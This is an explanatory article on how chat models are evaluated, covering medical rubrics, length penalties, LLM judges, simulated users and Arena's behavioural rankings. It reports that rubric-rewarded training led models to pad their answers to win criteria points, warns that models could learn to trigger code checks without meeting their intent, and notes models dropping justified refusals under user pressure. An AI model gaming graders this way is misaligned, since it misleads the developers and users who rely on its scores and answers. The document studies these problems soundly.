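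*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the benchmark's 1,135 criteria against medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual verification. Guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. A doctor may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but a model that follows the guideline would lose points on those 28. The criteria look sound on the whole, and outsiders could check them only because OpenAI had published them.

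### A price on length

HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, give the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so an answer loses 2.94 percentage points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 1,000 below. In the fever example, suppose the short answer has 900 characters and the long one has 5,000. The short answer's score rises from 80% to 83.2% and the long one's falls from 85% to 76.2%, so the short answer now ranks higher, which is more sensible. Arena and AlpacaEval estimate the effect of length from their comparisons, while this formula applies the same fixed rate to every model.

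Heo and colleagues applied a length penalty to four models, all run without extended reasoning: their own medical model, KMed-31B; Gemma 4, the open model they built it from; and two commercial models. For HealthBench Hard, they used a penalty of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters, taken from an OpenAI system card of October 2026.

| Model | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted |
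|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| KMed-31B | 50.2 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.9 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 |

Adjusting for answer length moves KMed-31B from first to third on HealthBench Hard. On HealthBench Professional, Claude leads before the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol leads after it. The scores imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. The adjustment deducts 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, and Claude would still lead if it deducted less than about 2.4. Adjusting for length is clearly better than not adjusting, but it can't show which of these two models is better.

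Setting the right penalty for length is difficult because longer answers usually also say more. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios and measured how scores rose with length. But the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The paper therefore treats its length-adjusted scores for ten models as a check on its results and does not claim to have removed the influence of length.

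### Do the models beat doctors?

In OpenAI's April 2026 results, physicians who had unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs GPT-5.4 in a workspace for doctors, scored 59.0. (GPT-5.4 did the grading, while Heo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the table above.)

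This is fairly weak evidence that the models give better advice. Doctors tend to write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. Under a rubric, a short answer loses points for whatever it leaves out, even if a colleague could ask about it in the next message. The length adjustment adds only 4 points to an answer of about 600 characters. Becker's Physician Leadership also notes that OpenAI built the benchmark that its own product leads.

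Scores also depend on how much of the conversation the system receives. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the user sends more than one message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that passing only the last message to their medical system lowered its score by about 6 points. If a user asks about a diet and then asks for a table of permitted foods, the second message makes little sense alone. Cruz and Rey-Blanco couldn't find out how OpenAI had handled multi-message conversations for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

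### Human-written and model-written criteria

HealthBench needed hundreds of doctors, so developers would like language models to write the criteria instead. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets of human preferences. They favoured pairs where appearances could mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one or sounded more confident.

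Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics had four to six criteria. LLM judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
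| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Rubrics written by the models themselves helped somewhat, but the seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written ones. Generating more criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, however many rubrics it sampled, but it reached 75% with only two human criteria.

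The models often wrote criteria for the wrong things. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched no human criterion.

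The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose some of their pairs because judge models had reasoned badly about them, which lowers the scores in the first two columns. Human preferences also determined which answer counted as right, which favors human criteria. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

The judges also made mistakes when they used human criteria. In one case the judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it was better explained. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones, so that good presentation can't make up for failing an essential requirement.

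### Criteria or an official answer?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested which part of a rubric makes grading reliable, using open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if scores depend only on who did the grading.

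For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the same judges grade the same answers again:

| What the judge could see | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and scoring levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but also removing the official answer sharply lowered reliability and raised scores by 7.4 percentage points. The judges' grading worsened most on questions they could check only against the official answer. They still graded a maths question well, because they could solve it themselves.

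This is compatible with RubricBench, where human criteria made a large difference. A criterion such as "notices that the interest rate is missing" helps the judge much as an official answer does, by specifying what a good response contains. In both studies, judges did well when someone had already worked that out.

Lin tested exam questions rather than chat, where most requests have no official answer. The essays were the closest thing to chat, and the judges scored all six versions of each essay within 4 percentage points of one another, whether they had a detailed rubric or nothing to grade from. The versions may have been equally good, but no human marker checked. Length was also much less of a problem than in HealthBench. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT's but scored about the same on average. An exam answer needs to make only a limited number of points, and extra text after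 that earns no marks.

### How reliably do judges apply each criterion?

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research tools on 65 questions with 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts (kappa = 0.53). They ranked the tools in the same order, but Gemini gave higher scores. It gave OpenAI's tool 77.1%, while Claude gave it 62.0%, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

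The judges disagreed on about 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into enough depth. A benchmark maker could raise agreement by dropping the analysis criteria, but the rubric would then reward coverage even more.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. It judged factual accuracy correctly 87% of the time. It recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. This was a small test of one inexpensive judge, but if others are similar, a criterion that penalises padding will often fail, and counting characters may work better.

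### When the rubric becomes the training reward

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a judge grading the model's answers during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported that this improved HealthBench results by up to a relative 31% over training on a judge's direct rating, as Heo and colleagues note. This is useful for training on requests with no single right answer, but it also makes a high rubric score the goal of training.

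Heo and colleagues compared two versions of this training. In one, the judge decided on each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted total. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. These were the results after 200 training steps:

| | Criteria scored separately | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training criteria met | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
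| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |

Scoring each criterion separately gave better results before the length adjustment and much worse ones after it. The answers were about twice as long. Judging from the scores, they ran to roughly 10,000 characters on HealthBench Professional, or several pages. Heo and colleagues suggest that adding points to an answer eventually stops raising a single overall score, because they no longer change the judge's impression, while each one still adds to a weighted total.

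The drop on HealthBench Hard, from 56.2 to 3.8, looks worse than it is because that benchmark penalizes length so heavily. Under HealthBench Professional's smaller penalty, the two versions would score about 37 and 44, so the overall-score version would still lead, but by 7 points instead of 28. Heo and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

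Other evidence points the same way:

- In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10 points and its average answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After adjusting for length, the gain was 4.6 points.
- Heo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which found that training with a weak judge raised rubric scores without a matching gain from reference judges. Even strong judges using rubrics sometimes preferred answers that judges without rubrics rated lower.

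Only part of the improvement is padding. Without extended reasoning, KMed-31B gained 27 points on HealthBench Hard's criteria for context awareness, 24 for completeness and 9 for accuracy, but lost 3 for communication quality. Its training had encouraged it to ask about missing information, which is probably useful because people in the medical trial described earlier often left out something the model needed. But a single total doesn't show how much of a gain comes from better questions and how much from longer lists.

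### Hidden criteria

A benchmark maker could keep the criteria secret, as others do with test questions, so that developers couldn't train on them directly. Secrecy would do less to prevent general checklist-filling, because a developer can write similar criteria and train on those. Heo and colleagues trained with rubrics other than HealthBench's, and the specialist model they used to train KMed-31B for consultations still improved from 23.0 to 46.0 on HealthBench Hard, before any adjustment for length.

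Keeping rubrics secret also undermines their main attraction, which is that a doctor can read a criterion and object to it. If OpenAI had hidden its rubrics, the 28 criteria that contradict guidelines might have gone unnoticed. Publishing most of the rubrics and hiding a comparable set would preserve some outside review and some protection against gaming. As with test questions, comparing a model's scores on the two sets could expose direct training on the published rubrics, but not padding, which would raise both scores.

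### Penalties

*WHBench* deducts 5 points when an answer fails one of its safety criteria but only 1 for a formatting fault. This is meant to stop a well-presented but dangerous answer from scoring well, but one still could. Passing that safety criterion earns 6 points, so failing it lowers the score by 11 points on a 150-point scale. An answer that failed nothing else would score about 93%, well above the 80% that WHBench counts as correct. A dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too, but capping the score after a serious safety failure would be more dependable.

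Penalties also do little if models rarely trigger them. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on another medical model, found that most of the points the base model lost on HealthBench were for omissions. The easiest way for such a model to score higher is to include more in its answers.

Developers can also tune their models to the length penalty. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the company that makes the system they tested, looked at which answer lengths scored best on HealthBench Professional and then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Under the standard penalty, the shorter answers should have gained about 4.7 points, so they had apparently lost 3 or 4 points on the criteria. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. Both score changes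 are small enough to be due to chance. Busy doctors might well prefer the shorter answers, but the study did not ask doctors which they preferred.

### Criteria checked by code

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses language models to turn written criteria into computer programs. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can deduct points from an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. Such a program always gives the same answer the same score, and anyone can inspect it. The fastest versions ran about 190 times as fast as an LLM judge.

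The best program picked the better of two arguments 91% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 without a rubric. On pairs of answers to HealthBench conversations, the best of nine versions was right 53% of the time, barely above chance, while GPT-5.5 reached 64%. This suggests that code struggles with the judgements that matter most in medical advice, although the researchers used a few general criteria for all the conversations rather than HealthBench's own rubrics.

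Code may also be easier to game. A program that looks for "seek emergency care" will find the phrase in "you don't need to seek emergency care." Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn, especially in training, to trigger such checks without doing what the criterion is meant to require. Code suits exact requirements, such as a word limit.

### Separate rubrics for training and testing

The developers of Cura 1T used feedback from HealthBench to refine the training data and choose between versions of the model, according to Heo and colleagues. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 50.3 to 66.2. One intermediate version scored 60.1 overall, but the developers discarded it because it did much worse on some conversations. The final model may be better, but its score is no longer independent evidence of that, because the developers used the benchmark to improve it.

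Using different rubrics for training and testing avoids this problem, and developers should do it routinely. But it doesn't help when both rubrics have the same weakness. Heo and colleagues used different rubrics, but both rewarded coverage, so the padded answers did well on both until the length adjustment. A better check would be to have doctors compare whole answers from before and after training, without a checklist, and choose which they would rather send to the patient.

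## Can simulated users show how a chat model fares with real people?

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a test conversation. It can find failures that single-question tests miss, at about 2% of the cost of paying people to play that role. But it doesn't reliably show how often real people would succeed, because most simulators explain themselves more fully than people do and are easier to please.

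### Requests that arrive in pieces

Most benchmarks put everything the model needs into one message. HealthBench includes longer conversations but grades only the model's next reply. Real people often begin with part of a request and add the rest as they think of it.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this matters. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, had a language model split each into pieces, and checked the results by hand. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation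 so far and rewording it.

The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of twelve. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the last piece arrives.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with 15 models in three ways: as the original request, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and piece by piece. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested:

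| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks when the request came piece by piece. When the same pieces were listed in one message, scores were 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones.

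The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on those answers after the user had supplied the missing facts. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below its 93.0% on the original requests. Someone whose chat has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

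Laban and colleagues describe the loss as mostly a drop in reliability rather than ability. A model's best runs scored only 16% lower, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. This split is partly a result of how they measured the two. If a task has only right and wrong answers, a model that goes from solving it in all ten runs to solving it in five still has perfect best runs, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. Still, the finding shows that the models could do most of the tasks some of the time.

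One objection is that the simulated user withholds more than a real person would, revealing at most one piece of information per message even if the model asks for everything at once. Laban and colleagues therefore also split 31 tasks into as few as two pieces, and both models they tried still did much worse than when they got all the information in one message. In other ways the test is easier than real life, because the simulated user always supplies all the information eventually, and a correct answer at any point ends the conversation and earns full marks.

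### Do newer models still lose track?

Models do worse when they get information one piece at a time, though how much worse depends heavily on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same method to 750 questions that require combining several facts. They tested ten models, with and without a system that searches documents before each answer, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. Without document search, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0 when the clues came one at a time, a loss of 17%. With document search, the loss was about 12%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in the test, lost 5.4 points with search, while Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

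These smaller losses don't show that models have improved since 2025, because the tasks are different and several of the ten models are old. The cause also seems to be different. With document search, listing all the clues in one message lowered scores by 5.8 points on average. Spreading the clues over several messages recovered 0.6 points, because the extra messages gave the search more chances. Most of the loss therefore came from rewording the question in a way that made the documents harder to find.

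Other 2026 studies found losses in longer conversations:

- In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), a user asked for a program and then for a series of changes, over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier.
- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next ones, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder, since the test has no one-message version to compare them with.
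- *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested whether models hold their position in medical conversations when a user keeps suggesting wrong answers. Larger models mostly kept a correct answer, but often gave up a justified refusal to choose one.

Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to wait until they had enough information before answering, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on requests given piece by piece from 44.7% to 71.7%. A model trained this way has also practised the format of the test, so its developer would need to check that it doesn't delay its answer when the user has already said everything. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists other methods, such as clearing the model's context at suitable moments.

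### How a simulator works

The simulated user in these experiments does little more than provide facts. A fuller simulator has a goal, a persona, a stopping rule and a scorer.

Suppose the task is a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. The goal describes what the tenant wants and knows, such as the amount, the moving date and the state of the flat. The chat model doesn't see the goal, so it has to draw out these details in conversation. The persona describes the tenant, who might write in short, lower-case messages and know nothing about housing law. Before the simulator writes each message, software gives it the goal, the persona and the conversation so far.

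The stopping rule determines when the tenant leaves, perhaps after getting a usable letter, losing patience, or sending ten messages. The scorer then grades the result. A program can do this if the task has a definite outcome, such as a changed flight booking. An LLM judge usually rates the letter, the conversation, or both when the task is to write a letter.

Each part can distort the result. If the goal spells out every detail, the simulator may paste the whole goal into its first message. If the stopping rule is weak, the simulator may keep chatting after a real person would have left. The scorer has all the weaknesses of LLM judges described earlier.

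### Agreement with human ratings

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested how well simulated users reproduce people's opinions of chat models. They paid 107 people to work with nine models on maths problems or on documents such as emails, stories and blog posts. The 909 resulting conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, and people gave the model a score out of ten for each one. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks and rated the resulting conversations.

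With simple instructions, GPT-4o wrote 90 words per message in maths tutoring, where people wrote about 16. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of each user, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. This shortened the messages to 24 words and brought the ratings closer to people's:

| Task | Rank correlation, simple instructions | Rank correlation, with profile | Cost per conversation, simulator and people |
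|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | $0.09 and $5.33 |
| Writing documents | 0.55 | 0.70 | $0.10 and $6.50 |

The correlations compare 27 averages per task, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or document type. They reveal little about single conversations. Even real people often disagree at that level, with two people who wrote about the same topic with the same model giving it different ratings 78.5% of the time.

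A correlation of 0.70 is also less impressive than it sounds. In the writing task, people rated seven of the nine models similarly and the two small Phi-3 models lower. If those two models took the six lowest of the 27 places, a simulator that could only tell them from the rest would reach a correlation of about 0.52. The result therefore shows that simulators can spot a weak model, but gives much less evidence that they can rank good ones.

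Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same human conversations they were trying to reproduce. A developer testing a new product has no such conversations yet and would have to guess what its users are like.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of real and simulated users using a method they call realsim. They took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, covering 16 areas from travel planning to mental health, and summarised each person's goal. Seven simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with GPT-4o-mini. Three were models prompted to play "a human user", and three were the same models given a persona suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned they have type 2 diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, had been trained to write like a user.

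| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 21 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 with persona | 5.2 | 412 | 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini with persona | 6.3 | 524 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 300 |

The persona made every prompted simulator wordier. SimulatorArena's profiles had the opposite effect, probably because they described how a person writes as well as who the person is.

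The simulated users also disclosed more about their relationships, past and plans, expressed joy more often, and gave much more positive feedback. This makes the chat model's job easier. For example, a model that never asks clarifying questions will look better with a user who has already explained everything.

Some of the difference in satisfaction may have other causes. The real people talked to various older models, which may have given worse answers. Liu and colleagues also included only conversations in which the person sent at least four messages about one task, which leaves out people who were happy with the first reply. Neither point explains why GPT-5.2 wrote 300 words at a time.

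### The same tasks with people

The most direct test is to replace the simulator with people and keep everything else the same. Two studies did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or return an order. The agent must follow the company's rules, and a program checks the company's database afterwards.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people attempt 165 of these tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with them. It did better with most of the prompted simulators and reached nearly 78% with some.

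Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each of 31 simulators resembled people. For each kind of behaviour, they compared its rate among simulated users, a, with its rate among people, b:

match = 100 × 2 × min(a, b) / (a + b)

When playing users, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for real people, a match score of 48 out of 100. An overall index averages scores for four groups of such behaviours with two other measures, which compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings between simulated and real users. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Models that rank higher on Arena were not reliably better at playing users.

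The scoring also had two faults that a realistic simulator would not have fixed. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures were successes, and that a third of those it marked as passes were failures or only partial successes. For the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

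*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers chose 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the rates differed a lot on particular tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

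Part of this is a statistical effect. The 18 tasks were sorted by only five simulated runs each, and when the agent failed a task five times in a row, this was often partly bad luck, so it would do better on average in new runs with the same simulator. There were also only three tasks at each level. The differences between groups of people, which would not have shown up with a single simulated customer, don't depend on this sorting. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people.

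People weren't a perfect standard either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations each for people and simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of those people may have misread instructions they had little reason to care about, whereas someone returning their own shoes would know which pair they meant.

### Training a model to play the user

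Chat models may make poor users because their developers trained them to be helpful and thorough. Telling them to behave differently doesn't always work. When Zhou and colleagues wrote new instructions for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some of its behaviours became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play the user. They took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write the user's next message, or to produce a special signal when the real user had left.

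UserLM-8b behaved more like a user in several ways. When the chat model said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the user for it, UserLM-8b stayed in its role as the user 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, which otherwise started answering the question itself. UserLM-8b was also much better at recognising when to end a conversation, and a detector of AI-written text usually classified its messages as human-written.

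GPT-4o solved 57.4% of a set of maths and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but no people did these tasks, so neither figure can be checked against human results. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in each task, while GPT-4o conveyed 85% when it played the user. UserLM-8b also often added requirements that were not in the task, such as that a program must not use Python's built-in function for finding the smallest number. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the failures.

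The customer-service study supports this suspicion. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it put nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each message as people did. The GPT-5.2 agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, but the added difficulty may not be realistic, since Zhou and colleagues attribute it to UserLM-8b's trouble following complicated role instructions.

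Newer trained simulators look better. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter simulator beat prompted versions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 on four tests of simulated chat users. Its lead over Claude was large on three of them but only 1.6 points on the fourth, which was based on writing documents. On Sotopia-Hard, a test of role-playing in social situations, GPT-5.5 led 70.9 to 66.4. A small trained model may now be the better choice for simulating casual chat, but a large prompted model still seems better at playing elaborate roles.

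### Predicting what people get right

In the University of Oxford's medical trial, described earlier, Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and those conversations did not predict the failures they saw with people. One likely reason is that simulators tend to volunteer information that people leave out. A simulator that writes unlike a person could still predict whether people would get what they needed, but this trial gives little reason to expect that.

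Chang and colleagues tested prediction more precisely in ChatBench, where people answered exam questions with the help of a chat model. After consulting the model, people corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong on their own and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the person copies out the question, the model answers it and the person submits that answer.

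Chang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to imitate these people, using their conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well several methods predicted which of those 159 questions people would get right with each chat model's help.

| Method | Correlation, people using GPT-4o | Correlation, people using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the question, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
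| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Prompted simulator from an earlier study | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Trained simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The prompted simulators predicted results with real people no better than asking the model directly, and for Llama they were clearly worse. They couldn't reproduce human mistakes, so they predicted perfect results on far too many questions. Compared with asking the model directly, the trained simulator was a good deal better for GPT-4o but only 0.04 better for Llama. The new questions came from the same few subjects as the training questions, so the trained simulator might do worse on other subjects.

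### Checking a simulator before trusting it

Simulators are already useful for finding faults. If a model fails to apply a condition that the simulated user set three messages earlier, its developer can see the mistake in the transcript, even if a real person would have worded the request differently. Simulators can also repeat the same conversations after every change to a model, which would be tedious and expensive with people. But claims about how often users will succeed, or which of two good models they would prefer, need evidence from real people.

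That evidence doesn't have to cover every task. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing models broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. Suppose model A scores 8 points higher than model B with a simulator. Having people complete 400 tasks with each model would cost about $5,000 at SimulatorArena's rates. It would measure the gap to within about 7 points, which could confirm an 8-point lead but not a 3-point one.

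The people a simulator is checked against should resemble the chat model's intended users, and the evaluator should report results for different groups separately. The conversations used for checking must be different from those used to build the simulator. It also helps to compare behaviour, success rates and ratings separately, since a simulator can match people on one and be far off on another. ChatBench suggests a further test that takes almost no effort, which is to check whether the simulator predicts people's results any better than giving the model the whole task in one message does.

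Running several simulators helps too. In the shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a difference of a few points between two agents could depend on that choice. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because most prompted ones are too cooperative in the same way. Developers who also use a simulator to train their model, as *MIMESIS* is designed to allow, should then test the model with a different simulator and with people, because it can learn to suit one simulator's way of talking.

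## Does users' behaviour show quality better than their votes?

Users' behaviour while working with a chat model can show things that a vote between two answers can't, such as whether the job was finished and how many corrections it took. But these measures can easily reward the wrong thing, as Arena found twice in the first five months of a ranking based on them. They are also harder for outsiders to check than votes.

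### From votes to records of work

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club wants a spreadsheet of membership fees. In an Arena battle, she would look at two versions and vote for one. If she works with a single model until the spreadsheet is ready, she leaves much more evidence. She might point out that two members appear twice, complain when the model removes only one of the duplicates, and then download the file. Each of these is a behavioural signal, a measure taken from what users or tools do during a session.

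Arena began ranking models this way in June 2026, using sessions from its Agent Mode. There, a model can search the web, write files and run commands as well as chat. The user works with one model without being told which it is, and Arena scores the session on several signals. It started with five:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task is an approval |
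| Praise against complaint | The user's messages about a task contain more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | The user corrects the model and accepts its fix |
| Bash recovery | After its own mistake causes a command to fail, the model needs few attempts to get one working |
| Tool hallucination | The model doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist |

Bash is a program for running typed commands on a computer. The first three signals depend on the user, and the last two depend on how the computer responds. Arena works out a separate ranking for each signal and averages the rankings into an overall score.

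In Agent Mode, Arena could see whether users downloaded their work and what each session cost, which a vote on two finished answers would not show. In one week around the launch, Agent Mode handled 160,480 tasks, and users downloaded their work more than 50,000 times. Some models with low list prices turned out to be expensive, because they took more steps or because users needed more messages to get what they wanted.

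### Estimating a model's effect

Arena picks the model for each session at random and compares its results with those of a fixed mix of models:

effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome with the baseline mix

The baseline mix normally gives every model an equal share. Suppose there are three models, and users confirm success on 62% of tasks with model A, 58% with B and 45% with C. The average for the mix is 55%, so A's effect is +7 percentage points, B's is +3 and C's is −10. If A's figure came from 2,000 tasks, its margin of error would be about 2 points.

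The calculation also has to allow for some models appearing more often than others. If A and B each handled 45% of the sessions and C only 10%, the plain average would be 58.5%, and A's advantage would appear to be only 3.5 points. Arena therefore weights each session by the model's share of the baseline mix divided by its actual chance of selection. Here, each of C's sessions would count 4.5 times as much as each of A's, bringing the average back to 55%. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking stays current as new models arrive.

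Because the scores are relative, a model's score can change even if its behaviour doesn't. If a fourth model joined with a success rate of 75%, the average for the mix would rise to 60% and A's effect would fall from +7 to +2. In the ranking that Arena (2026) published on 13 August, Claude Opus 5 scored +12.19% at its "High" setting, relative to an average over 49 models. A later ranking could include different models, so the same score there could reflect a different success rate.

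### What random assignment can and can't do

If users chose their own models, professional programmers might take their hardest jobs to the most expensive one, which would make that model look worse than it is. Random assignment spreads hard jobs and fussy users evenly across models, apart from chance differences. Hiding the model's name also keeps brand loyalty from affecting the feedback.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Each model had worked on a different, non-random set of jobs, so Zhang warns readers not to rely on the study's comparisons between models.

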